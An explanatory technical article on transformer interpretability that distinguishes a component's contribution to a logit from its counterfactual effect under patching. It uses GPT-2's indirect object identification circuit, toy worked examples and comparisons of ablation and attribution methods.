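# Contribution to an output versus counterfactual effect on it in neural network interpretability

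## How a transformer adds up its answer, and two questions about each part

Contribution and counterfactual effect both measure how much one part of a neural network matters to the network's output. A part's contribution is the share of the output that came from it on a particular input. Its counterfactual effect is how much the output changes when a researcher replaces the part's activation (the numbers it produces) and reruns everything that depends on it. Researchers use both measures, often in the same study, to work out how language models arrive at their answers. The two values can be similar or very different, depending on the part of the model.

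Both measures belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does by the mechanisms inside it. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's parameters, so a developer can have a capable model without knowing how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy as reverse engineering, which means breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Researchers use measures of importance in the last two steps, and most of this work studies one kind of network, the transformer.

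### From tokens to logits

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. A second vector marks the token's position. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, each vector has 768 entries. The model makes all later updates to these vectors by addition.

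Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no processing. A layer "reads" from it by applying a linear map to the current total and "writes" to it by adding an output vector.

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. To update a position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It then takes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the streams at those positions and adds the result to the stream at the position being updated. Researchers say that a head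 "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it copies. The head's query and key matrices determine the weights, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows each attention layer and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies the results by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the layer's neurons.

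GPT-2 small has 12 layers of each kind and 12 heads in every attention layer. Leaving constant bias terms aside, the stream at the last token therefore ends up as a sum of 157 vectors:

$$x_{\text{final}} = \underbrace{x_{\text{embedding}}}_{1} + \underbrace{\sum h}_{144 \text{ heads}} + \underbrace{\sum m}_{12 \text{ MLP layers}}$$

The model then turns this sum into a prediction. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The unembedding matrix has one column of 768 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's column with the normalized vector is that token's score, called its logit. Softmax exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the probability of each possible next token.

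Since the unembedding is linear, a token's logit splits into pieces, one for each vector in the sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the whole prediction in this form in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Normalization divides the stream by a number that depends on the entire stream, so changing one component's output rescales the pieces belonging to all the others. If one treats this divisor as a constant, the sum is exact again.

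A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually work with the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, which is unaffected by anything that raises both equally. It equals the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out that it is also a projection of the stream onto one fixed direction, the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference for experiments that replace activations, in part because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

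### One sentence and twenty-six heads

Much of what researchers know about the two measures comes from a single small task. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives the drink. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and ran GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 of them. The mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its mean probability was only 49% because other continuations also had some probability. One reason to prefer the logit difference here is that it compares only the two names.

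A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this, and traced the behavior to a circuit (a subset of the model's components that together carry out a task) of 26 attention heads in seven groups. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

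| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
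| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little of the copying normally, and more of it when the name movers are missing |

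On average, the name movers put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token after the first MLP layer and passed it through a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding, as though the head had attended only to that name. For each of the three name movers, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

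Experiments on the circuit need a contrast to the example sentence. Wang and colleagues built contrasting prompts from the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no single name is the right answer. Activations from these prompts still carry the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Sentences from the original task would have been a poorer source of replacement activations, because a name repeats in every one, so averaging their activations would preserve the information about repetition that the circuit relies on. The model's pass on the sentence under study is called the clean run, and its pass on the contrasting prompt is called the corrupted run.

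Other contrasts pick out different components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several for this same task. One keeps both names in place but has Mary do the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John". A name still repeats, so a comparison with this prompt will miss any component that detects only the repetition. Changing all the names, as Wang and colleagues did, picks out the widest range of components.

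When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average over the contrasting prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst groups they found produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly the size of the original logit difference. They also left the MLP layers largely unexamined.

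The circuit also describes only one trained model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six solved the task at least 98.9% of the time, but the smallest set of heads that carried the answer contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the others. The task applies to more models than the circuit does, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers it in six, including LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

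Sharkey and colleagues question the use of heads as units at all, arguing that networks do not naturally divide into heads, neurons or layers, since one head may perform several unrelated functions and one representation may span several layers. Both measures apply equally well to other units, such as a fixed direction in the residual stream, so this concern affects which units a researcher chooses more than which measure.

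### What head 9.9 wrote, and what happens without it

The model scores "Mary" well above "John" on the example sentence. The output of head 9.9, a name mover, is one of the 157 vectors the model adds up to compute those scores.

One question is how much of the score for "Mary" came from this head. We can answer it using only the run that actually happened, by assigning each component the part of the score that came from its own vector. These parts add up to the total, and the head's part is its contribution.

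The head's counterfactual effect is the change in the score for "Mary" when a researcher replaces the head's output, for example with its output on the prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie. To measure this effect, the researcher has to run the model again from layer 9 onward.

The two answers can differ because the model computes later terms in the sum from the running subtotal. Removing one term lowers the total by that term's value only if everything else stays the same. Every head in layers 10 and 11, and every MLP layer from layer 9 on, reads a stream that includes what 9.9 wrote, and any of them may produce something different once that is gone. The normalization divisor shifts as well. The effect also depends on whether 9.9's output is removed or replaced with another value.

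Researchers do not always use separate terms for contribution and counterfactual effect. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of single heads, saw the logit difference fall for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and concluded that these heads "contribute positively" to it. That wording probably did little harm in their experiment, because they held all the other attention heads fixed, but it could mislead readers badly in an experiment that lets the later heads' outputs change in response.

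The two questions can have very different answers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this for neural networks with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit at the same time and the bottle shatters, though either rock would have been enough to break it. If the rocks hit equally hard, each contributed half of the total force. Removing either rock alone would have no effect on whether the bottle broke, because the other would still break it, but removing both would leave it whole. The two effects, each measured with the other rock still thrown, therefore add up to zero even though the two contributions add up to the total force.

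The useful answer depends on what someone wants to know. Someone asking where the force came from needs the split into halves, while someone trying to save the bottle needs to know that stopping Suzy alone won't save it.

Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is awkward for anyone who defines causes by the difference they make. "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," wrote David Lewis, whose theory is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). If we apply that test to one rock at a time, we find no cause of the breakage, which Mueller calls an uncomfortable conclusion. Lewis thought such symmetrical cases should not decide between theories, because people have no clear judgment about them. Interpretability researchers can rely less on judgment because they have the full record of what each component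 wrote and can rerun the model with any component altered, which lets them quantify both answers.

As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of anything as symmetrical as the two rocks. He noted that the effects of components pushing toward the same answer usually add up, and that removing any one of them has some measurable effect. An asymmetrical version is well documented, though. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which uses the 26-head circuit as one of its test cases, starts from the observation that other components often change their behavior when a researcher removes one, so the effect of the removal understates the removed component's contribution.

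## Contribution: the share a component wrote on the actual input

A component's contribution is the part of a computed value that a stated rule assigns to it on the clean run, where nothing is replaced. For the model's output, the usual rule is direct logit attribution, which can be derived from the residual sum.

### From the residual sum to one number per component

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the vectors that add up to the final stream $x$ at the last token, and let $u_t$ be the unembedding column for token $t$. Write $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation that the final layer normalization divides by, $\gamma$ for its learned scale (the gain) and $\beta$ for its learned shift. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are both linear, so doing them to each component and adding the results is the same as doing them to the sum. That leaves the division, and direct logit attribution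 holds $\sigma(x)$ constant at its value on the clean run:

$$C_i(t) = \frac{\gamma \odot (c_i - \bar{c}_i)}{\sigma(x)} \cdot u_t$$

Here $\bar{c}_i$ is the mean of the entries of $c_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adding up over the components gives

$$\sum_i C_i(t) = \text{logit}_t - \beta \cdot u_t$$

The leftover term is the same on every input. Many newer models use RMS normalization, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean or adding a shift. In those models, the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

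McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, applied the rule to whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They fixed the normalization divisor at its clean value, which makes each layer's effect on the logits linear and matches the unembedding the model actually performed. They also showed that the result corresponds to a direct effect. Normalizing each output by its own size would make small and large outputs equally long, and the pieces would no longer sum to the logits. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, point out that the divisor still varies slightly between prompts, so a head that writes the same vector on two prompts can get two different contributions.

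A toy model with a two-number stream and RMS normalization shows the arithmetic. The normalization's gain is (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 1) for "Mary" and (0, 4) for "John". Three components write to the stream, which ends up at (7, 1). The root mean square of 7 and 1 is 5, so the normalization divides each component's output by 5 and multiplies it by the gain.

| Component | Output | After divisor and gain | Contribution to "Mary" | Contribution to "John" | Contribution to the logit difference |
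|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 2) | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Head | (7, 0) | (2.8, 0) | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| MLP | (−2, −1) | (−0.8, −0.2) | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | (2.8, 0.2) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The MLP lowers the logit for "Mary", so its contribution to that logit is negative. Because some contributions are negative, another component's share can exceed 100%. The head, for example, contributes 2.8 to a logit difference of 2.2, a share of 127%. The embedding raises the logit for "Mary" but raises the logit for "John" more, so its contribution is positive for the "Mary" logit and negative for the difference. McGrath and colleagues worked with single logits and dealt with this by first subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary, which gives a contribution of zero to any component that raises every token's logit equally.

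Contributions also add up almost exactly in real models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B prompts with twelve sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a new sentence to label. The summed contributions matched the model's logit difference between the two labels with a mean error of 0.045 nats (one nat equals one unit of logit difference). The average difference was +0.68. Attention heads in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66, heads in layers 21 to 29 +0.14, and the late MLP layers −0.11.

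Gao and Gao call this an accounting identity and do not count it as a test of their explanation, because the parts would add up equally well if the explanation were wrong. They also note that, under this method, credit goes to whichever component wrote to the answer last. In other experiments, they traced the answer to the heads in layers 21 to 29, which collect the labels that the later heads copy to the output.

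### Splitting a head by the tokens it read

A head's output is itself a sum, with one term for each token the head attends to:

$$h = \sum_j \alpha_j \, f(x_j)$$

The weight $\alpha_j$ is the head's attention to position $j$, and $f(x_j)$ is the normalized stream at that position multiplied by the head's value and output matrices. Projecting each term separately gives one contribution per source token. The weights also depend on the input, but this step treats them as constants, much as the earlier step did with the divisor. Elhage and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment in which one runs a model twice, records every attention pattern on the first run, and imposes those patterns on the second. In a model with only attention layers, and with normalization set aside, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Because the weights are treated as constants,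 no component gets credit for influencing where a head attends.

Chughtai and colleagues used the split to study how the open model Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they compared the contribution from the subject ("The Colosseum") with the contribution from the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head if the subject's contribution was on average more than ten times the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse was true. Subject heads wrote facts about the subject whether or not those facts answered the prompt. For example, one still promoted "basketball" when the correct completion was Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads promoted many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject.

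The heads in between are the best argument for splitting. Such a head favors the right answer overall, but splitting its output by source token shows two separate additions, one from the subject that favors the correct country and one from the relation that favors countries in general. Chughtai and colleagues admit that the tenfold boundary is somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that the split can mislead on longer prompts, because a model moves information between positions. A term labelled "relation" identifies the position the head read from, but some of the information there may have been moved from the subject.

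Attention weights alone are a poor guide to these contributions. Suppose the toy head puts half its attention on "Mary" and half on "the", and the vectors it reads there are (12, 4) and (2, −4). The weighted vectors are (6, 2) and (1, −2), which add up to the head's output of (7, 0). The "Mary" term contributes 2.8 to the logit for "Mary" and the "the" term contributes zero, although both tokens received the same attention. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) cites a similar finding in real models by Kobayashi and colleagues: a model may attend strongly to a token whose transformed vector is small, particularly when the token is a frequent and uninformative word. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) adds that the parts of a layer other than attention can also considerably change how much of each token ends up in the layer's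 output.

### Closeness to the sum as an alternative

Projection needs a direction to project onto, and the unembedding supplies one only at the end of the model. Halfway up the stack there is a sum of vectors but no obvious token to compare them with. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, wanted a score for every connection in the network, so they asked how close each vector lies to the sum it joins. If $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, then

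$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

$$\text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

$\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Ferrando and Voita start from the final stream and work downward, keeping only the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold. The procedure needs a single forward pass and replaces no activations.

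The rule comes from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. Earlier work had scored each vector by its length, so a long vector counted as important whatever its direction. Ferrando et al. preferred absolute values to squares because a few entries in these models are far larger than the rest and would dominate the result if squared.

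In the toy model the final stream is (7, 1), so $\lVert y \rVert_1 = 8$. The head's output is at an L1 distance of 1 from the final stream, so its proximity is 8 − 1 = 7. The embedding is at a distance of 6, so its proximity is 2. The MLP's output is at a distance of 11, which would give −3, but the rule replaces negative values with zero. The importances are therefore 78% for the head, 22% for the embedding and 0% for the MLP. Direct logit attribution gave the same MLP a contribution of −1 to the logit for "Mary".

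Clipping at zero is useful because the scores then behave like percentages. But it also gives a score of zero to any vector that points against the sum, however large, which hides much of what happens where components cancel. Anyone looking for components that work against an answer therefore needs the signed version. Less obviously, clipping also gives zero to a vector that points exactly along the sum but is at least twice as long, because its distance from the sum is at least the sum's own length. The projection would give that vector at least 200% of the credit.

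### Carrying shares through nonlinear steps

Direct logit attribution traces a contribution back only to the component that wrote it. Crediting the earlier components that fed into that one requires following shares through the nonlinear steps in between. Contextual decomposition does this forwards. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split an activation into a "relevant" part, which comes from the component under study, and an "irrelevant" remainder, and push both through every later step. A linear step acts on each part separately. When a step multiplies two quantities, they count only the product of the relevant parts as relevant and put the other terms in the remainder. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn by rules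 meant to keep the total the same. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list the rules for transformers, most of which make a nonlinear step linear by freezing the attention weights, the normalization divisor, or the factor by which an activation function scales its input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) stresses that such rules change only the backward pass, not the model's forward computation.

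### What the number depends on besides the run

All these methods work from a complete record of what the model computed, yet they can give the same component different amounts of credit. The record determines what each component wrote, but the credit assigned for it also depends on several further choices.

A component's contribution depends on the point of comparison. Direct logit attribution compares the component's output with zero, so if a head writes the same vector on every prompt, that vector is counted in full each time. Suppose the toy head writes (5, 0) on average over many prompts and (7, 0) on this one. Its contribution is 2.8, of which 2.0 comes from the average and 0.8 is specific to this prompt. Someone asking why the model predicted "Mary" here probably cares more about the 0.8. Hsu and colleagues often start from this deviation from the mean and treat the mean itself as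 irrelevant.

Biases raise a similar difficulty. An attention layer in GPT-2 sums the outputs of its heads and then adds a constant bias vector, which belongs to no particular head. Ferrando and colleagues, in the 2022 paper on mixing, leave this vector as a separate term. Hsu and colleagues divide biases between the relevant and irrelevant parts in proportion to their size. If the relevant part of a number is 3, the irrelevant part is 1 and the bias is 4, the parts become 6 and 2.

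Products are harder, because there is no neutral way to divide one. Take 2 × 3 = 6. Setting either factor to zero loses the entire 6, so each could claim all of it. Common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Credit to the 2 | Credit to the 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the 2 as a constant | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Multiply each factor by its own gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Divide the product equally | 3 | 3 | 6 |
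| Contextual decomposition, with one factor relevant at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Transformers contain many such products, and the forward pass does not determine how to divide the credit for them. An attention head multiplies weights by value vectors, and the usual treatment gives all the credit to the values. Each neuron in a modern gated MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. Jafari and colleagues divide the credit for that product equally between the two, to avoid counting it twice. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice explicit. It assigns one weight to each of the two paths into a neuron, and one to each of the query, key and value paths into a head, and requires only that each set of weights sum to one. A weighting of 80 to 20 would credit the factors above with 4.8 and 1.2.

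The choice of components also matters, because a small total for one component can hide large contributions that cancel within it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) breaks contributions down into features, which are directions that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) has found and that often match a recognizable idea. In one example, the final layer contributed only +0.7 to a logit difference of +4.31. Within that layer, features for verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but features for "assume" and related verbs, among others, cancelled most of this.

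Signed contributions at least stay consistent when a researcher changes the level of detail, because the parts of a layer always add up to the layer. Clipped scores can change with the level of detail. For example, splitting the toy head into its "Mary" and "the" terms and reapplying the proximity rule lowers the head's total importance from 78% to 75%. Ferrando and Voita observed that MLP layers generally score higher than attention heads in their graphs, which they expected because they had split the attention layers into small pieces and left the MLP layers whole.

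Even when the rule and the set of components are fixed, two networks that compute the same function can have different contributions. Suppose the constant (5, 0) in the toy head's output comes from a bias on its value vectors. Attention weights sum to one, so this bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends. A second network could remove the bias from the head and add (5, 0) to the attention layer's shared bias instead. The layer's total output, and everything computed from it, would be the same in both networks for every input. But the head contributes 2.8 to the logit for "Mary" in the original network and 0.8 in the second.

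Training could have produced either arrangement. Subtracting the head's average output first would remove this disagreement, since the remainder contributes 0.8 in both networks. It would not settle how to divide a product among its factors or where to draw the boundaries between components. A contribution is therefore a definite number only once someone has stated the rule for calculating it, and comparing contributions from papers that use different rules is risky.

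### Sensitivity and decodability

Researchers also compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes. Jafari and colleagues describe raw gradients as capturing sensitivity to small perturbations, but sensitivity alone doesn't measure how much a component wrote. In the toy model, with the divisor fixed and later layers set aside, the gradient of the "Mary" logit is (0.4, 0.2) for the embedding, the head and the MLP, because all three add to the same stream. Their contributions are 1.2, 2.8 and −1.0, since a contribution is the dot product of that shared gradient with what the component wrote. A component that wrote nothing would have the same gradient but a contribution of zero.

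A gradient can also be tiny where a dependence is strong. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. If nearly all of the head's attention is on that token, a small change hardly moves the attention weights, so the gradient attributes little to the earlier occurrence, even though it determined where the head attends. The split by source token doesn't capture this dependence either, because it holds the attention weights constant.

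A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Its success shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the information contributes to the answer. Suppose a fourth component in the toy model writes (1, −2) when a sentence is in the past tense and (−1, 2) when it is in the present. A probe on the component's output could identify the tense every time, but the component would contribute zero to the logit for "Mary" in both cases, because the two entries cancel after the gain. It would still contribute to the logit for "John", whose unembedding vector points in a different direction.

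## Counterfactual effect: what changes when a component is replaced

The method for measuring counterfactual effects comes from statistics, where researchers developed it to study subjects such as medical treatments and hiring decisions. Interpretability papers have adopted its vocabulary but use the terms in conflicting ways.

### Intervening on one activation

McGrath and colleagues describe a transformer as a structural causal model, in which the input tokens are set from outside and a fixed function computes each activation and logit from earlier variables. An intervention on an activation $Z$, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the function that computes $Z$ with the constant $z'$. Nothing earlier in the network can then affect $Z$, while everything later is computed as usual, using the new value.

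If $Y$ is the output of interest, usually the logit difference, the counterfactual effect on an input $x$ is

$$E = Y(x) - Y(x \mid do(Z = z'))$$

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) subtracts in this order, so the effect is positive when the component helped.

Medical researchers can rarely compute such a difference for one person. Pearl (2001) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* that measuring some effects would require testing the same patients both with and without a treatment, which is seldom feasible. Interpretability researchers don't have this problem, but McGrath and colleagues note that their work is difficult because a network has an enormous number of variables, few of which have an obvious meaning.

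*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this approach to language models. It treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, meaning intermediate variables through which a change in the input affects the output. Its test case was gender bias, measured by comparing the probabilities of two continuations of prompts such as "The nurse said that". Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularizing causal methods in the field.

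### Total, direct and indirect effects

A head's total effect is the change in the output when a researcher patches the head and lets every later component respond. Its direct effect is the change when the researcher patches the head but holds every other component at its clean value. Its indirect effect is the change when the head keeps its clean value and the later components take the values the patch would have given them.

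The toy model shows how far a component's contribution can differ from its counterfactual effect. Suppose the head writes (2, 0) on a corrupted prompt instead of (7, 0), and patching in that output makes the later MLP write (0, −1) instead of (−2, −1). The embedding and the divisor stay the same.

| Intervention | Head | MLP | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 0) | (−2, −1) | 2.2 | |
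| Patch the head, freeze the MLP | (2, 0) | (−2, −1) | 0.2 | Direct: 2.0 |
| Patch the head, let the MLP respond | (2, 0) | (0, −1) | 1.0 | Total: 1.2 |
| Keep the head, give the MLP its response | (7, 0) | (0, −1) | 3.0 | Indirect: −0.8 |

Measuring the total effect takes three forward passes: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt to get the replacement, and one on the clean prompt with the replacement in place. The direct effect needs only the first two. Because the other components' outputs stay fixed, the researcher can subtract the head's old output from the final residual stream, add the new one, and apply the final normalization and unembedding. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher records how the later components respond in the third pass, then puts those responses into a clean run.

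Only components at the last token can have a direct effect on the answer, because a signal from any other position has to pass through an attention head to reach the last token. The duplicate token heads, which work at the second "John", therefore have a direct effect of zero, no matter how much the answer depends on them.

Effects from different papers need converting to the same sign convention before they are compared. McGrath and colleagues subtract the intact value from the patched one, so their effects have the opposite sign from those here. They write that a layer's direct effect equals its contribution. With zeros as the replacement and the divisor fixed, this holds for the subtraction order used here, but under their own definition the direct effect is minus the contribution. Wang and colleagues report the change in the logit difference after patching, so a drop in their results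 is a positive effect here.

Papers also use different names for the effect of replacing a component, which can be confusing. Mueller and colleagues call it the component's indirect effect, while McGrath and colleagues call it the component's total effect because they treat the component as the cause. Mueller and colleagues follow mediation analysis, which treats the prompt as the cause and the component as an intermediate step, so any effect that passes through the component is an indirect effect of the prompt.

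### Path patching

Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads affect a chosen part of the model without going through other heads. Their method, path patching, has a sender (the head under study) and one or more receivers, and it uses four forward passes:

1. Run the contrasting prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender patched and all other heads frozen, and save the values this produces at the receivers.
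4. Run the original prompt once more with the receivers set to those saved values, let everything after them respond, and measure the logit difference.

When the receiver is the final stream, this gives what Wang and colleagues call the head's direct effect on the logits. Their direct effect differs from the one defined above because they recompute the MLP layers and normalization in the third pass, so any route from the sender through a later MLP counts as direct. In the toy model, path patching would give the head an effect of 1.2, not 2.0.

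The receivers can also be the inputs that other heads use to compute attention. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by choosing the name movers' queries at the last token as receivers, then looking for senders whose replacement lowered the logit difference.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream, has four paths:

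$$G = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the path that runs through both layers, one gives $x_3$ the corrupted input and the other three copies the clean one.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a small attention-only model. That account involves only a few paths, including one through a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. They gave only those paths the clean input and scored the account by how closely the model's loss on each token matched the original. A score of 0% meant the account did no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% meant a perfect match. The account scored 28%. Including first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 49%, so about half of the behavior still depended on paths outside the expanded account.

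### Choosing a replacement

None of these effects has a definite value until someone chooses what to put in the component's place. The common choices remove different things.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything the component wrote, including its average output | An unusual value if later layers rely on that average |
| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever is constant across the set |
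| Output on a random input from the same task | Information about this input | Information about the other input |
| Output on a matched corrupted prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Optimal constant | Information about this input | The constant that does the least damage on average |

The toy head writes (7, 0) on the clean prompt, (5, 0) on average and (2, 0) on the corrupted prompt. With the divisor fixed, its direct effect is 2.8 when its clean output is replaced with zeros, 0.8 when it is replaced with the mean output and 2.0 when it is replaced with the output on the corrupted prompt.

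Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its mean over the three-name prompts rather than with zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant. They also found that zeros gave noisy results. They averaged only over sentences built from the same template because grammatical roles fall at different positions in different templates.

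McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 other prompts in their dataset. On average, this brought the patched layer's own contribution close to zero, but the results varied widely between replacements. The result from a single random replacement may therefore mostly reflect which replacement was chosen.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information that later layers use, and it can also "spoof" those layers by supplying false information. For example, replacing the head's output with its output from a sentence about Alice removes "Mary" but also promotes "Alice". The false information may conflict with what the rest of the network carries, producing a combination that never arose in training. Deletion is the relevant effect for measuring how much the model depends on a component.

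To reduce spoofing, they look for the single constant that does the least harm across the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x \mid do(A = a)),\; M(x)\big)$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $L$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from it. $a^*$ has no closed formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. In principle, no replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the expected loss of a random choice is an average of the constants' expected losses, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

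On the name task, Li and Janson measured how much each replacement raised the loss for every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the increase under optimal ablation was 11% of the increase with zeros, 18% of that with random inputs and 33% of that with the mean. Li and Janson attribute the rest of the increase under those three replacements to spoofing. The increase under optimal ablation was 89% of that with the corrupted prompt. These two methods also ranked the components most similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zeros and the corrupted prompt.

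The corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the original, so it may leave useful information in place. Optimal ablation's loss measures distance from the intact model's prediction, so removing a component that made the right answer less likely raises the loss just as removing a helpful one does. Optimal ablation also assigns zero importance to a component that writes the same vector throughout the task, while direct logit attribution counts that vector's contribution in full.

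### The metric and the inputs

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions, the size of the units, and whether the researcher ablates the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the published circuit studies the paper compares made the same six choices.

These choices can reverse the sign of an effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares corrupting the second "John" in the name task by replacing it with "Mary", which gives another valid sentence, with corrupting it by adding random noise to its embedding. Head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance with noise but not with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by detecting the repeated name. The noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention to the first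 "John", so the experiment probably measured the head when it was not working normally. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with an ordinary substitute prompt.

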